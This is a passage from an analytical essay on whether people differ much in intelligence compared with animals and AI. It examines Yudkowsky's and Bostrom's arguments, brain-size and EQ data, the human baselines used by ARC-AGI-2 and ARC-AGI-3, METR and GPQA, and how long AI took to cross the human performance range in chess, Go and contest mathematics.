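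The list of brain parts doesn't support this view very well. A comment in *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* points out that mice have all three parts too, so the same reasoning would put mice next to Einstein. Chimpanzee brains are even closer to ours. *Chimpanzee brain morphometry utilizing standardized MRI preprocessing and macroanatomical annotations* (Vickery, Hopkins and colleagues, 2020) describes striking similarities between the major folds of human and chimpanzee brains, despite "profound differences in overall brain size".

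Yudkowsky could instead argue from ancestry. Vickery and colleagues put the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees seven to eight million years ago, while our species is a few hundred thousand years old at most. Evolution has therefore had far less time to make people differ from one another than from chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky also argues that minds far more intelligent than Einstein's are possible. He says human brains evolved for hunting deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He compares doing physics with such a brain to building a very fast car out of Jello. His examples of greater minds come from science fiction, such as the Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and he admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy. His point about arithmetic doesn't depend on fiction, since any pocket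 calculator is better at it than we are. But the possibility of much greater minds doesn't show that humans differ little from one another, since Einstein could be far ahead of ordinary people and still fall far short of what is possible.

### What Bostrom added

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned the comparison into a forecast. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, writes in the review *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky and concludes that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to human than from average human to Einstein. In the TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Amara transcript), Bostrom imagines many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten",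 he says, referring to a leading theoretical physicist.

If Bostrom is right, a system at the level of an ordinary person is close to the level of the best humans, and machines would meet the ordinary-person and expert standards at almost the same time.

Davis calls the comparison "true and important" but denies that it supports the forecast. He argues that the abilities that made Einstein exceptional are rare, so we know less about them than about the abilities everyone has, and they might take longer to build. He also disputes that making a human-level machine bigger and faster would be enough to make it superintelligent. He says a machine that runs ten times as fast saves time, but a slower one could do the same things if we waited. This underrates speed, because a physicist who needed ten lifetimes to solve a problem would never solve it, but his point about rare abilities is harder to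 answer.

### The case for a wide human range

Yudkowsky showed his diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. By his account, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, and attributed the disagreement to a "cultural gap", since he had read about Jupiter Brains (hypothetical planet-sized computers) at twelve. His essay doesn't give Hofstadter's reasons. Hofstadter may have thought that people differ enormously, or only that a scale should end with the most intelligent being we know of.

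The discussion post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that cognitive ability varies widely among humans. It claims that in mathematics, physics, programming, music, fiction and games, the median practitioner is often much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. The poster guesses that Magnus Carlsen is 10 to 1,000 times as far above the median human at chess as the median is above a "dumb human". The post also suggests that the best chess players are closer to perfect play than to the median person. LeCun and his colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from the fact that Carlsen loses to computers.

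These are mostly impressions, but there are some measurements. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, which found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. All these people were already in the field, so most were probably above average. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large compared with the space below it. It also warns that nobody knows how much such gaps reflect general ability rather than training or qualities like persistence.

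Replies to the discussion post raised three problems. The poster had said that a median person could not have invented general relativity or solved a Millennium Prize problem. One reader called this circular, arguing that we pick such examples because almost no human can do them, so we could find some however narrow the human range was. The poster accepted the objection but still thought that median people contribute very little to a field like pure mathematics.

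A second reader attributed most of the gap to training, since the median person a thousand years ago couldn't write or do arithmetic. A third cited the psychologist David Wechsler, who in 1935 compared the best and worst of a thousand people at abilities with a natural zero, such as running, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good as the worst.

Wechsler's narrow range of abilities and Shockley's wide range of research output can both be right. Research takes several abilities, and a failure in one can waste the others. Suppose a physicist is 50% better than her colleague at each of six things, from choosing a problem to writing up the result, and the effects multiply. She will produce about eleven times as much (1.5 to the power of 6), although the two differ by less than a factor of two in each ability.

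Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, considers another way similar brains could perform very differently. He had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw how slowly chess programs had moved from the level of poor players to that of champions. He notes that brains do very complicated calculations whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of the game's blocks, and it is extremely slow. People may likewise have similar brains and differ mainly in how much of their computing power they can use for chess or algebra.

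### Choosing a unit

Alexander also considers whether the everyday picture is right. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, so that humans span most of the scale. These numbers are invented, and Yudkowsky could invent different ones, so the question is whether any real measurement favours one set.

Which of two differences is larger often depends on whether we subtract or divide. Alexander points out that a bacterium and an elephant differ less in absolute size than two subspecies of blue whale do. That is correct in tonnes, but the elephant is many trillions of times as heavy as the bacterium, while one whale is perhaps twice as heavy as the other. The difference in tonnes matters when loading a ship, but the ratio is more useful to a biologist studying how differently two animals are built.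 Intelligence has no agreed unit like the tonne. IQ doesn't provide one because, like the g factor, it only compares people with one another, and a score of 200 doesn't mean twice as much intelligence as a score of 100.

Three sets of figures show how much the choice matters. The first is the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body. The second is brain volume, using Alexander's ranges for chimpanzees and for a sample of 46 men. The third is the number of attempts it took to learn to pick the odd object out of a set, from a 1960s experiment that a reader of the discussion post found.

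| Measure | Step | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQ | Mouse (0.5) to chimpanzee (2.5) | 2 | 5 |
| EQ | Chimpanzee (2.5) to human (7.5) | 5 | 3 |
| Brain volume, cm³ | Largest chimpanzee (500) to smallest human (1,050) | 550 | 2.1 |
| Brain volume, cm³ | Smallest human (1,050) to largest human (1,500) | 450 | 1.4 |
| Attempts needed to learn | Chimpanzees (1,310) to children aged 4 to 6 (760) | 550 | 1.7 |
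| Attempts needed to learn | Children aged 4 to 6 (760) to the best humans (138) | 622 | 5.5 |

The step in EQ from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human as a ratio, but smaller as a difference. Alexander says he doesn't know which measure to use. In brain volume, the range among humans is nearly as large as the gap between the species as a difference, but considerably smaller as a ratio. In learning, the human range and the gap between the species are about equal as differences, but the human range is much larger as a ratio. The learning figures are weak evidence because they come from a single old experiment and compare small children with the best humans, so part of the difference among humans is probably due to age.

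### Checking the brain figures

Alexander's EQ values agree with those that biologists usually give. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) puts the human figure at around 7 to 8, and explains that EQ became the favoured stand-in for intelligence because it singles out humans. Brain size alone does not, since an elephant's brain is three to four times as heavy as ours. Because people favour EQ for ranking humans first, it is poor evidence of how far ahead of other animals we are.

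EQ is also a poor guide to ability in other species. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* (2022) notes that EQ can't explain how capuchin monkeys compare with gorillas, because their abilities don't match their EQs. The same article gives humans an EQ of seven relative to other mammals but only three relative to other primates. According to *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (2013), several researchers think absolute brain size explains differences in ability among primates better than EQ does.

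The formula behind EQ is now in doubt as well. It assumes that brain size plotted against body size gives a straight line on logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies size by the same amount. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that the line is curved for mammals and concluded that earlier findings about relative brain size should be re-examined. The curve accounts for the low EQs of large species, which biologists had tried to explain in other ways. Neither the ratio of 5 to 3 nor the difference of 2 to 5 is therefore strong evidence about intelligence.

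The human brain volumes agree better with other studies. *Sex-related variability of white matter tracts in the whole HCP cohort* (2024) reports an average of 1,290 cubic centimetres for men, with a standard deviation of 102. If volumes follow a bell curve, the largest and smallest brains among 46 men should differ by about 450 cubic centimetres, which matches Alexander's sample. *Topographic volume-standardization atlas of the human brain* (2021) measured men and women and left out the brain's fluid-filled spaces, so its figures are lower, from 921 to 1,274 cubic centimetres. That range of 353 is still about four fifths of the difference between its smallest human brain and Alexander's largest chimpanzee brain, a similar proportion to that in Alexander's figures.

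But this comparison is strange, because a range grows with the number of people in the sample. Among a thousand men it would be about 660 cubic centimetres, more than the gap to the chimpanzees. Comparing typical members of each group avoids this problem. Two men picked at random differ by about 115 cubic centimetres on average, whereas the average man is about 900 above the middle of Alexander's chimpanzee range. By this measure, humans differ little from one another and greatly from chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky says.

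Even so, the largest human brain probably doesn't belong to an Einstein, or the smallest to a village idiot. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and intelligence among 18,426 people in Britain, which means that volume accounts for about 8% of the variation in their scores. Men's brains are larger than women's on average, but there is little or no difference in average intelligence. Alexander acknowledges that most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller, so people could differ in intelligence much more than they do in brain size.

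### Brain design, performance and effect on the world

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "distance" for three things. Yudkowsky mainly means difference in brain design, or how much one brain would have to change to become like another. AI Impacts and the discussion post mean difference in performance, or how much better one person does at a task. Bostrom also considers effect on the world, since he argues from the power that humans gained over nature. Alexander treats several of these as interchangeable when he first summarises Yudkowsky's argument, saying that the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial whether measured by brain structure, evolutionary work or performance on tasks.

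People whose brains have the same design can differ greatly in what they can do. A child born 20,000 years ago with a brain exactly like Einstein's would have grown up unable to do any physics, and would have had little effect on the world. The bodies of good and bad runners are also nearly identical in design, yet AI Impacts reports that the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. So Yudkowsky can be right that Einstein and the village idiot have almost the same brain, even if the discussion post is also right that they are very far apart at physics.

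Claims about effect on the world also need separate evidence. Davis notes Bostrom's observation that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power. Davis replies that a much larger increase during the evolution of earlier animals had no such result. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, with a far bigger brain than ours but no great power over us.

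Bostrom's observation also casts doubt on the scale he borrowed. If a modest change to an ape's brain led to cities and spacecraft, then small changes in design can have enormous consequences, and the similarity of human brains is not a good reason to think that people have nearly equal abilities. Someone who holds both views has to explain why small differences mattered so much between species but matter so little among humans. One possible explanation is that humans gained something we all share, such as language, and that later differences are minor by comparison.

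Forecasting AI also requires an estimate of what AI Impacts calls development effort, or how hard it is to build a machine at each level of ability. AI Impacts argues from genetics that the similarity of human brains doesn't show that getting from an ordinary person's level to Einstein's would take little effort. Every generation is born with new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would vary in ability whether or not the human brain was easy to improve. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. As an extreme case, AI Impacts cites people who are brain-dead, whose brains often have much the same structure as anyone else's. Nobody would infer that a machine at their level was almost as capable as a living person, or that the remaining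 work would be easy.

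## How the choice of human comparison group changes the verdict on AI

If people differ as little in ability as Yudkowsky thinks, it should hardly matter which people we compare an AI system with. We can't settle this from the similarity of human brains, but test scores can help. Judging by those scores, the choice seems to matter only while the system's score lies between the scores of different groups, because outside that range it does either worse or better than all of them.

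### Who took ARC-AGI-2

The second set of ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, has two very different human scores. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the test, it listed 100% for a "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the panel's average. AI systems get two tries at each task, and ARC Prize applied the same limit when counting the tasks people solved.

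The human comparison group for ARC-AGI-2 consisted of 407 paid volunteers, whom ARC Prize describes as members of the general public in San Diego. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the volunteers worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes, for $115 to $150 plus $5 for each task they solved. ARC Prize says about nine or ten people tried each task. The volunteers differed considerably in speed and accuracy, but neither their occupations nor their experience of programming, mathematics or puzzles was clearly related to how well they did.

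On ARC Prize's puzzles, comparing an AI system with programmers or with shop assistants would probably give much the same verdict, as ARC Prize intended. The verdicts would differ on a test like GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The average is less certain than a single figure suggests. Chollet and colleagues give several others from the same testing.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
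| 60% | The average that ARC Prize listed at the launch, for the hidden tasks on which it scores AI systems |
| 62% | Successful attempts in the whole study, including attempts at tasks that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 66% | Test grids that people solved, as a share of those they attempted |
| 75% | Successful attempts, with the results combined task by task |
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved |

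The 60% human average may be too high even for the 120 hidden tasks. One reader estimated from a chart in the paper that an average of about 4.8 people solved each of those tasks. If nine or ten people tried each one, the human average was about 50%.

The averages also depend on effort. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a task that lasted more than five seconds as an attempt, so people who briefly looked at a puzzle and moved on were recorded as failing it. Participants earned $5 for each task they solved and had 90 minutes, so it made sense to skip the difficult ones. The averages might have been higher if people had had a reason to persist.

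### How the same people can score 60% and 100%

Suppose nine people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, whatever the others do. The chance that all nine fail is 0.4⁹, or about 0.03%. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸, or about 0.35%. In every other case at least two succeed, so

P(at least two succeed) = 1 − 0.4⁹ − 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ ≈ 99.6%

"Humans solve 100%" and "the average person solves 60%" can describe the same people. The first figure depends heavily on how many people tried each task, and the same rule would also raise a model's score. If a model solved 30% of tasks on each run, and its runs were independent, it would succeed at least twice in nine runs on 80% of the tasks. A model's runs are probably less independent than nine different people, but comparing one model with a whole panel is still unfair.

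The calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which they aren't. Here are three invented sets of tasks on which the average person scores 60%.

| Chance that any one person solves a task | Average score | Tasks that at least two of nine people solve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 99.6% |
| 95% on half of the tasks, 25% on the other half | 60% | 85% |
| 100% on three fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

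ARC Prize's real tasks also varied in difficulty, and it reached 100% partly by dropping those that fewer than two people had solved. Tasks had to meet this condition to be included, so the 100% is little evidence of how hard people find puzzles of this kind. Some very hard tasks will also have passed by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a task, there is still a 26% chance that at least two people in a random group of nine will solve it.

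People vary in ability, just as tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose 60% of people could solve every task and the rest could solve none. A random group of nine would contain at least two solvers 99.6% of the time, and the average score would be 60%, but each person would score either 0% or 100%. An AI system that scored 70% would beat only the 40% of people who solved nothing. If everyone instead had a 60% chance of solving each task, the same system would beat almost everyone. The real testers were somewhere between these extremes, so neither of ARC Prize's headline figures shows what share of people a system has overtaken.

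### When AI passed the average person

In May 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%, and Chollet and colleagues treat anything below 5% as noise. The best score rose to 54% by the end of the year, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached about 85% in February 2026.

In May 2025 the choice of human comparison group made no difference, because an AI score of 3% was far below all of them. A system that scored 54% had passed the average person if that average is 50% on the hidden tasks, but not if it is 60%. A system that scored 85% had passed every human average in the table, so replacing one average with another changes the date when AI passed the average person by only about two months. The choice between the average and the panel matters more, because a system at 85% still fails about 18 of the 120 hidden tasks, each of which at least two people have solved.

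It is harder to say how the system compares with the best individual. The testers attempted an average of about 33 test grids each, so hardly any can have tried all 120 tasks. A very good solver might get nearly all of them right, or might always miss a few that someone else would solve at once.

The first ARC puzzles provide some evidence about individuals. Two people who checked the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a similar set of hidden tasks, or 88% with much more computation. An independent study, *H-ARC* (2024), tested people on the public evaluation tasks and found an average score of 64.2% after three tries. If the sets were about equally hard, o3 did better than the average person in the study but worse than both checkers. Chollet and colleagues say that o3 passed the "nominal human baseline", which is true only if that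 baseline is the *H-ARC* average.

*H-ARC* also shows how much the rules affect the human score. The average was 47.8% after one try and 60.2% after two. Some participants dropped out, so the average after three tries ranges from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on how the researchers filled in the missing results. ARC Prize listed 64.2% for the average person, the same as the *H-ARC* figure for three tries, beside AI systems that had two. The two-try average of 60.2% would have been a fairer comparison.

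### ARC-AGI-3 and the people who didn't finish

The third set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes testing 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. ARC Prize planned for ten people to try each game and considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level. It then described the games as 100% solvable by humans.

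ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public games that total 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games, on which ARC Prize scores AI systems, are harder. The figures for single games are very uncertain because each game had about ten players. If six of ten people finish a game, the true rate in the population could plausibly be from about 25% to almost 90%.

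ARC Prize scores a machine by how many moves it needs. For each level, it ranks the people who completed that level by number of moves and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If that person needed *h* moves and the machine needs *a*, the score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with h / a capped at 1.15. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level that it doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, so the last of five levels is worth a third of the game.

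When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%, which the foundation contrasted with 100% for humans. The forum commenter momom2 called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to produce a striking result. The complaint is fair about the human figure, because a person scores 100% by matching the baseline on every level, and people who never completed a level don't affect that level's baseline.

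One public game with eight levels shows how much difference this makes. Five of its eleven players finished every level, three completed six levels, which earns at most 58%, and three completed two or fewer, which earns at most 8%. The eleven players therefore averaged at most about 64%, and probably less, since some will have taken more moves than the baseline. But even half of 64% is far more than 0.50%, so in March 2026 AI systems were well behind ordinary people whichever way one counted.

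By September, GPT-6 Astra may already have matched the average human tester when run with ARC Prize's standard software. Its score of 62.7% seems well short of human performance if humans score 100%, but it is close to the most that those eleven players could have averaged, and Astra was playing harder games. ARC Prize has released human replays only for the public games, so outsiders can't check whether Astra matched the average tester.

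Astra's other score, 99.9%, is easier to interpret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter for OpenAI's models, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the baseline. That baseline is the median among people who completed the level, although the summary calls it the "median tested human". If only 42% of players finish a game, the median finisher on its last level did better than about 79% of everyone who tried the game. Leaving out the people who failed made the March models look worse, but it makes Astra's result more impressive than ARC Prize's wording suggests.

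### Equal conditions for people and machines

The adapter keeps Astra's earlier reasoning and summarises long histories so that they fit in the model's context window. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard software held back an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by doing neither. ARC Prize keeps the standard software because it wants to treat every company's models alike and thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that software.

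ARC Prize's reason is a good one for comparing models with each other. Mixing the two conditions can exaggerate progress. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. For comparing a model with people, the adapter seems closer to equal conditions, since a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a move ago. Letting the model write and run programs, however, would give it an unfair advantage. ARC Prize also tested Astra this way, and pointed out that its human testers had no such tools, nor even a scratch pad.

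Even under equal conditions, the costs would differ. Astra's run with the standard software cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it.

### Timing skilled people

ARC puzzles take minutes and need no training. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, wants to measure longer technical work, such as writing software or finding a security flaw, so it pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. In its 2025 paper "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks", METR averaged the times of those who succeeded, then estimated the task length at which a given model fails half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of four hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take these people four hours, however long the model takes.

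METR compares AI with experts, but its expert times are less reliable for long tasks than for short ones. Hiring a professional for several days is expensive, and the professional may give up, so for most tasks longer than a working day, METR estimates the time instead of measuring it. The newest models' time horizons depend largely on these tasks. The average also excludes people who fail, as in ARC-AGI-3, so the recorded time may be shorter than a typical professional would need.

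Even among skilled people, familiarity with the work greatly affects how long it takes. METR gave some problems from its own software to outside contractors and to the software's maintainers, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. If a model had a horizon of four hours measured against the contractors, its horizon on the same work would be 13 to 48 minutes measured against the maintainers. That difference equals two to four doublings of the horizon.

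The choice of comparison group has less effect on the trend. If maintainers are always ten times as fast as contractors, every model's horizon is a tenth as long when measured against maintainers, and the doubling time stays the same. But familiarity may help more on a week-long project than on a short repair. In that case, horizons measured against maintainers would grow more slowly.

The right comparison group depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to use a model or hire a freelancer should use the contractors' times, since the freelancer would also be new to the code. If it is considering replacing an engineer who has worked on the code for five years, it should use her time instead.

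### How good human baselines are

The ARC tests have better human data than most. Charts that compare a model with "humans" often leave out who those people were, and the groups vary widely. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a system for playing visual games, uses human figures from three sets of tests. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from members of the public who completed the levels. The figures for AI GameStore, another set of games, are the medians of the people who played each game, out of 106 recruited through a website. The figures for Baby Vision, a set of picture puzzles, come from 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

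Sometimes the most useful comparison group is missing. The review *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that researchers had tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. This makes it difficult to say when the programs passed the average player.

A poorly described human comparison group matters less when the gap between people and AI is large. *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) reports on a test of 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or what somebody intends to do. People scored 93.1%, and Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%. The article calls the people a control group but doesn't describe them or give their number. Graduates might do slightly better on such questions than other adults, but an ordinary group of people seems unlikely to score 40 points lower.

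In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models and found many shortcomings. They published recommendations and a checklist for reporting how many people took part, how researchers recruited and paid them, and whether they worked under the same conditions as the model. Each of these can change a result. For example, ARC Prize's payments gave people a reason to skip hard puzzles. ARC Prize reports in its ARC-AGI-3 paper that a few testers rushed through the games looking for easy ones, and that it excluded their sessions.

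Companies don't consistently report the details of their human comparison groups. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge, developers should report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, what resources they could use and how testers recruited them. Developers with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers included some of the information the standard covers, but often inconsistently, and a few items appeared in none of the reports.

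### Scores for named groups

Google DeepMind has proposed a more systematic comparison in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Researchers would test AI systems on a wide range of mental abilities, using tasks the systems can't have seen in training. They would give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults, then place each system within the range of human scores for each ability. A system might, for example, reason better than 90% of adults but learn worse than 95% of them. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and launched a competition to build the tests, so the framework was still largely a plan at that point.

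This would answer the question for anyone who takes the ordinary person as the standard. Those who prefer experts, such as physicists, would need a separate sample of them, because a representative sample of a thousand adults contains hardly any. Even then, the comparison would cover only test performance. *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* warns that a system can beat people on a test of "reading comprehension" without being better at reading in general.

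Much of the dispute about whether a system has matched humans on a test would disappear if researchers named their comparison groups in advance and published every person's score. The groups could include a representative sample of adults, people with relevant training and the best performers in the field. Everyone would need the same number of tries, as much time as the task requires and tools comparable to the machine's. The results should include people who gave up.

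ARC Prize could do part of this now. It has already released step-by-step records of all 342 plays of its public games, so anyone can work out how each player would have scored. For the private games, it could publish the players' scores without the records, to avoid revealing how to win.

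## How long AI takes to get from beginner to best human performance

If people differ as little in ability as Yudkowsky's scale from mouse to Einstein implies, an AI system at a beginner's level should soon match the best human. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 fits this expectation, as the best AI score rose from 3% to well above the human average in about nine months. But in chess, machines took half a century to get from beginner to champion.

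### Games and pictures

AI Impacts (2020) published case studies of how long AI took to cross the human range, which runs from an untrained beginner to the best human performer on a task.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program with a beginner's rating, 1957 | A program with a higher rating than any human, 2006 | About 49 |
| English draughts | Arthur Samuel's program, about 1956 | Chinook draws six games with the world champion, 1994 | About 38, at least 33 |
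| Go | Programs better than beginners, some time before 1987 | AlphaGo, 2017 | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Programs that could beat a new player, 1998 | AlphaStar beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 21 |
| ImageNet (naming what a picture shows) | A program beats untrained people, 2012 | A program beats a trained person, 2015 | 3 |

The chess dates depend on Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 800 as a beginner's rating. The end date of 2006 is fairly secure, because the program Rybka was then rated 2,902 and the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that it was the better player overall. The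 start date comes from an unsourced graph in a book by Moravec. Another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1,000 by about 1950, which would make the crossing longer.

The evidence for draughts is weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates Samuel's program to beginner level by 1956 partly because IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points when shareholders saw it play. A later history of the game also says that it easily beat novices. At the top of the human range, Chinook became champion because Marion Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer after six draws, so it was probably close to his level but had not shown that it was better.

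*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has to rely on informed guesses about early programs, because they didn't play in tournaments and had no ratings. It dates the end of the crossing to May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match. That October, a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version would have won even 11% of its games against Ke, the October version should have won more than half of its games against him.

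Korzekwa (2020) bases its start date for StarCraft, a real-time war game, on private conversations with people who write programs for it. The endpoint falls short of superhuman play, since AlphaStar beat MaNa, a professional who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. How AlphaStar ranks against human players depends on whether it is allowed to give commands faster than a human can. Their match was also in StarCraft II, a later game than the one the 1998 programs played.

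ImageNet looks like an exception partly because its human range is so short. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set its beginner level by testing five people, a mix of AI Impacts researchers and friends, who were allowed five guesses per picture and got between 74% and 89% right. The program that marks the start scored 84.7%, better than their median of 81% but worse than the best of them. The endpoint is the better of two people who practised on a few hundred pictures and then had an error rate of 5.1%. Hardly anyone practises sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after ten years of practice, whereas the endpoint in chess is the best of the many people who have practised that long.

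Progress can also be slow over a small part of the range. Aysja Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, looked at programs that detect this eye disease in photographs. The first, in 1996, was already nearly at expert level. It found 88% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84% of healthy ones, while eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%. A Google program matched the doctors in late 2016. Johnson estimates that crossing the human range took about ten years, but the dates she gives are twenty years apart.

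### Graduate-level science questions

Language models have crossed some ranges much faster. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written to be hard to answer with a web search. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after more than half an hour with unrestricted web access. Experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised.

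Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the proportion *k* that they know follows from their score *s*:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

The outsiders then knew about 12% of the answers and the experts 53%, or 65% with the correction. GPT-4 had already passed the outsiders when the test came out in late 2023. It scored 39%, which corresponds to about 19% on the same scale.

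It is harder to date when AI passed the experts, because most later results are for GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that its model o1 had scored 77.3% on Diamond and beaten PhD-level experts the company had recruited. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* lists 69.7% for those recruits, but 81.2% for the experts in the original study. The test's creators chose the Diamond questions partly because those same experts had answered them correctly, so the second figure is probably too high. The same selection explains why the outsiders score 22% on Diamond, worse than guessing.

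AI passed the experts by the lower standard in September 2024 and by the higher one that December, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. Both came less than two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The best models have since reached about 95%, according to *GPQA Diamond* by Vals AI, which no longer tests new models on the benchmark.

This crossing covers a different part of the human range from the one in chess. The outsiders were highly educated people working outside their own fields, and the experts were typical PhDs rather than top scientists. But each expert answered questions only in her own field, while the model had to answer questions in all three.

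### Contest mathematics and programming

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems a year for the world's best school pupils, so a model can't have seen them in training. A perfect score is 42.

| Year | System | Score | Conditions and grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28, silver standard | Experts translated the problems into formal language, and the programs ran for days. Mathematicians graded the answers for the company |
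| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35, gold standard | Worked in ordinary language within the human time limit. The olympiad certified the result |
| 2025 | An unreleased OpenAI model | 35, gold standard by the company's account | Former medallists graded the answers for the company |

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the certified result than to producers' reports of their own systems. The certified result shows that AI had reached gold-medal level by July 2025, but not that it had passed the best contestant, since 35 points is one whole problem short of full marks.

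We can't use the olympiad alone to date when AI began moving from beginner to best human performance, because most people would score nothing on it. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 problems in that year's AIME, an easier American exam for strong high-school students. Four months later, o1 averaged 11.1 with one attempt at each problem. When the researchers had it make 1,000 attempts and used a scoring program to pick the best, it averaged 13.9, which would put it among the top 500 students in the country.

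Programming contests show a similar jump. In OpenAI's simulations of contests on the website Codeforces, GPT-4o had an Elo rating of 808, better than 11% of human competitors, and o1 had a rating of 1,673, better than 89%. Chess programs would have taken about 20 years to gain those 865 points at their average pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that by 2025 the best systems could beat all but the very best programmers at programming contest questions.

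These are company figures, and contest rules affect them. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a version of o1 with extra training ranked in the middle of the field when it was limited to 50 submissions per problem, as human contestants were. When it was allowed 10,000, it passed the gold-medal score.

### Crossing times across many tasks

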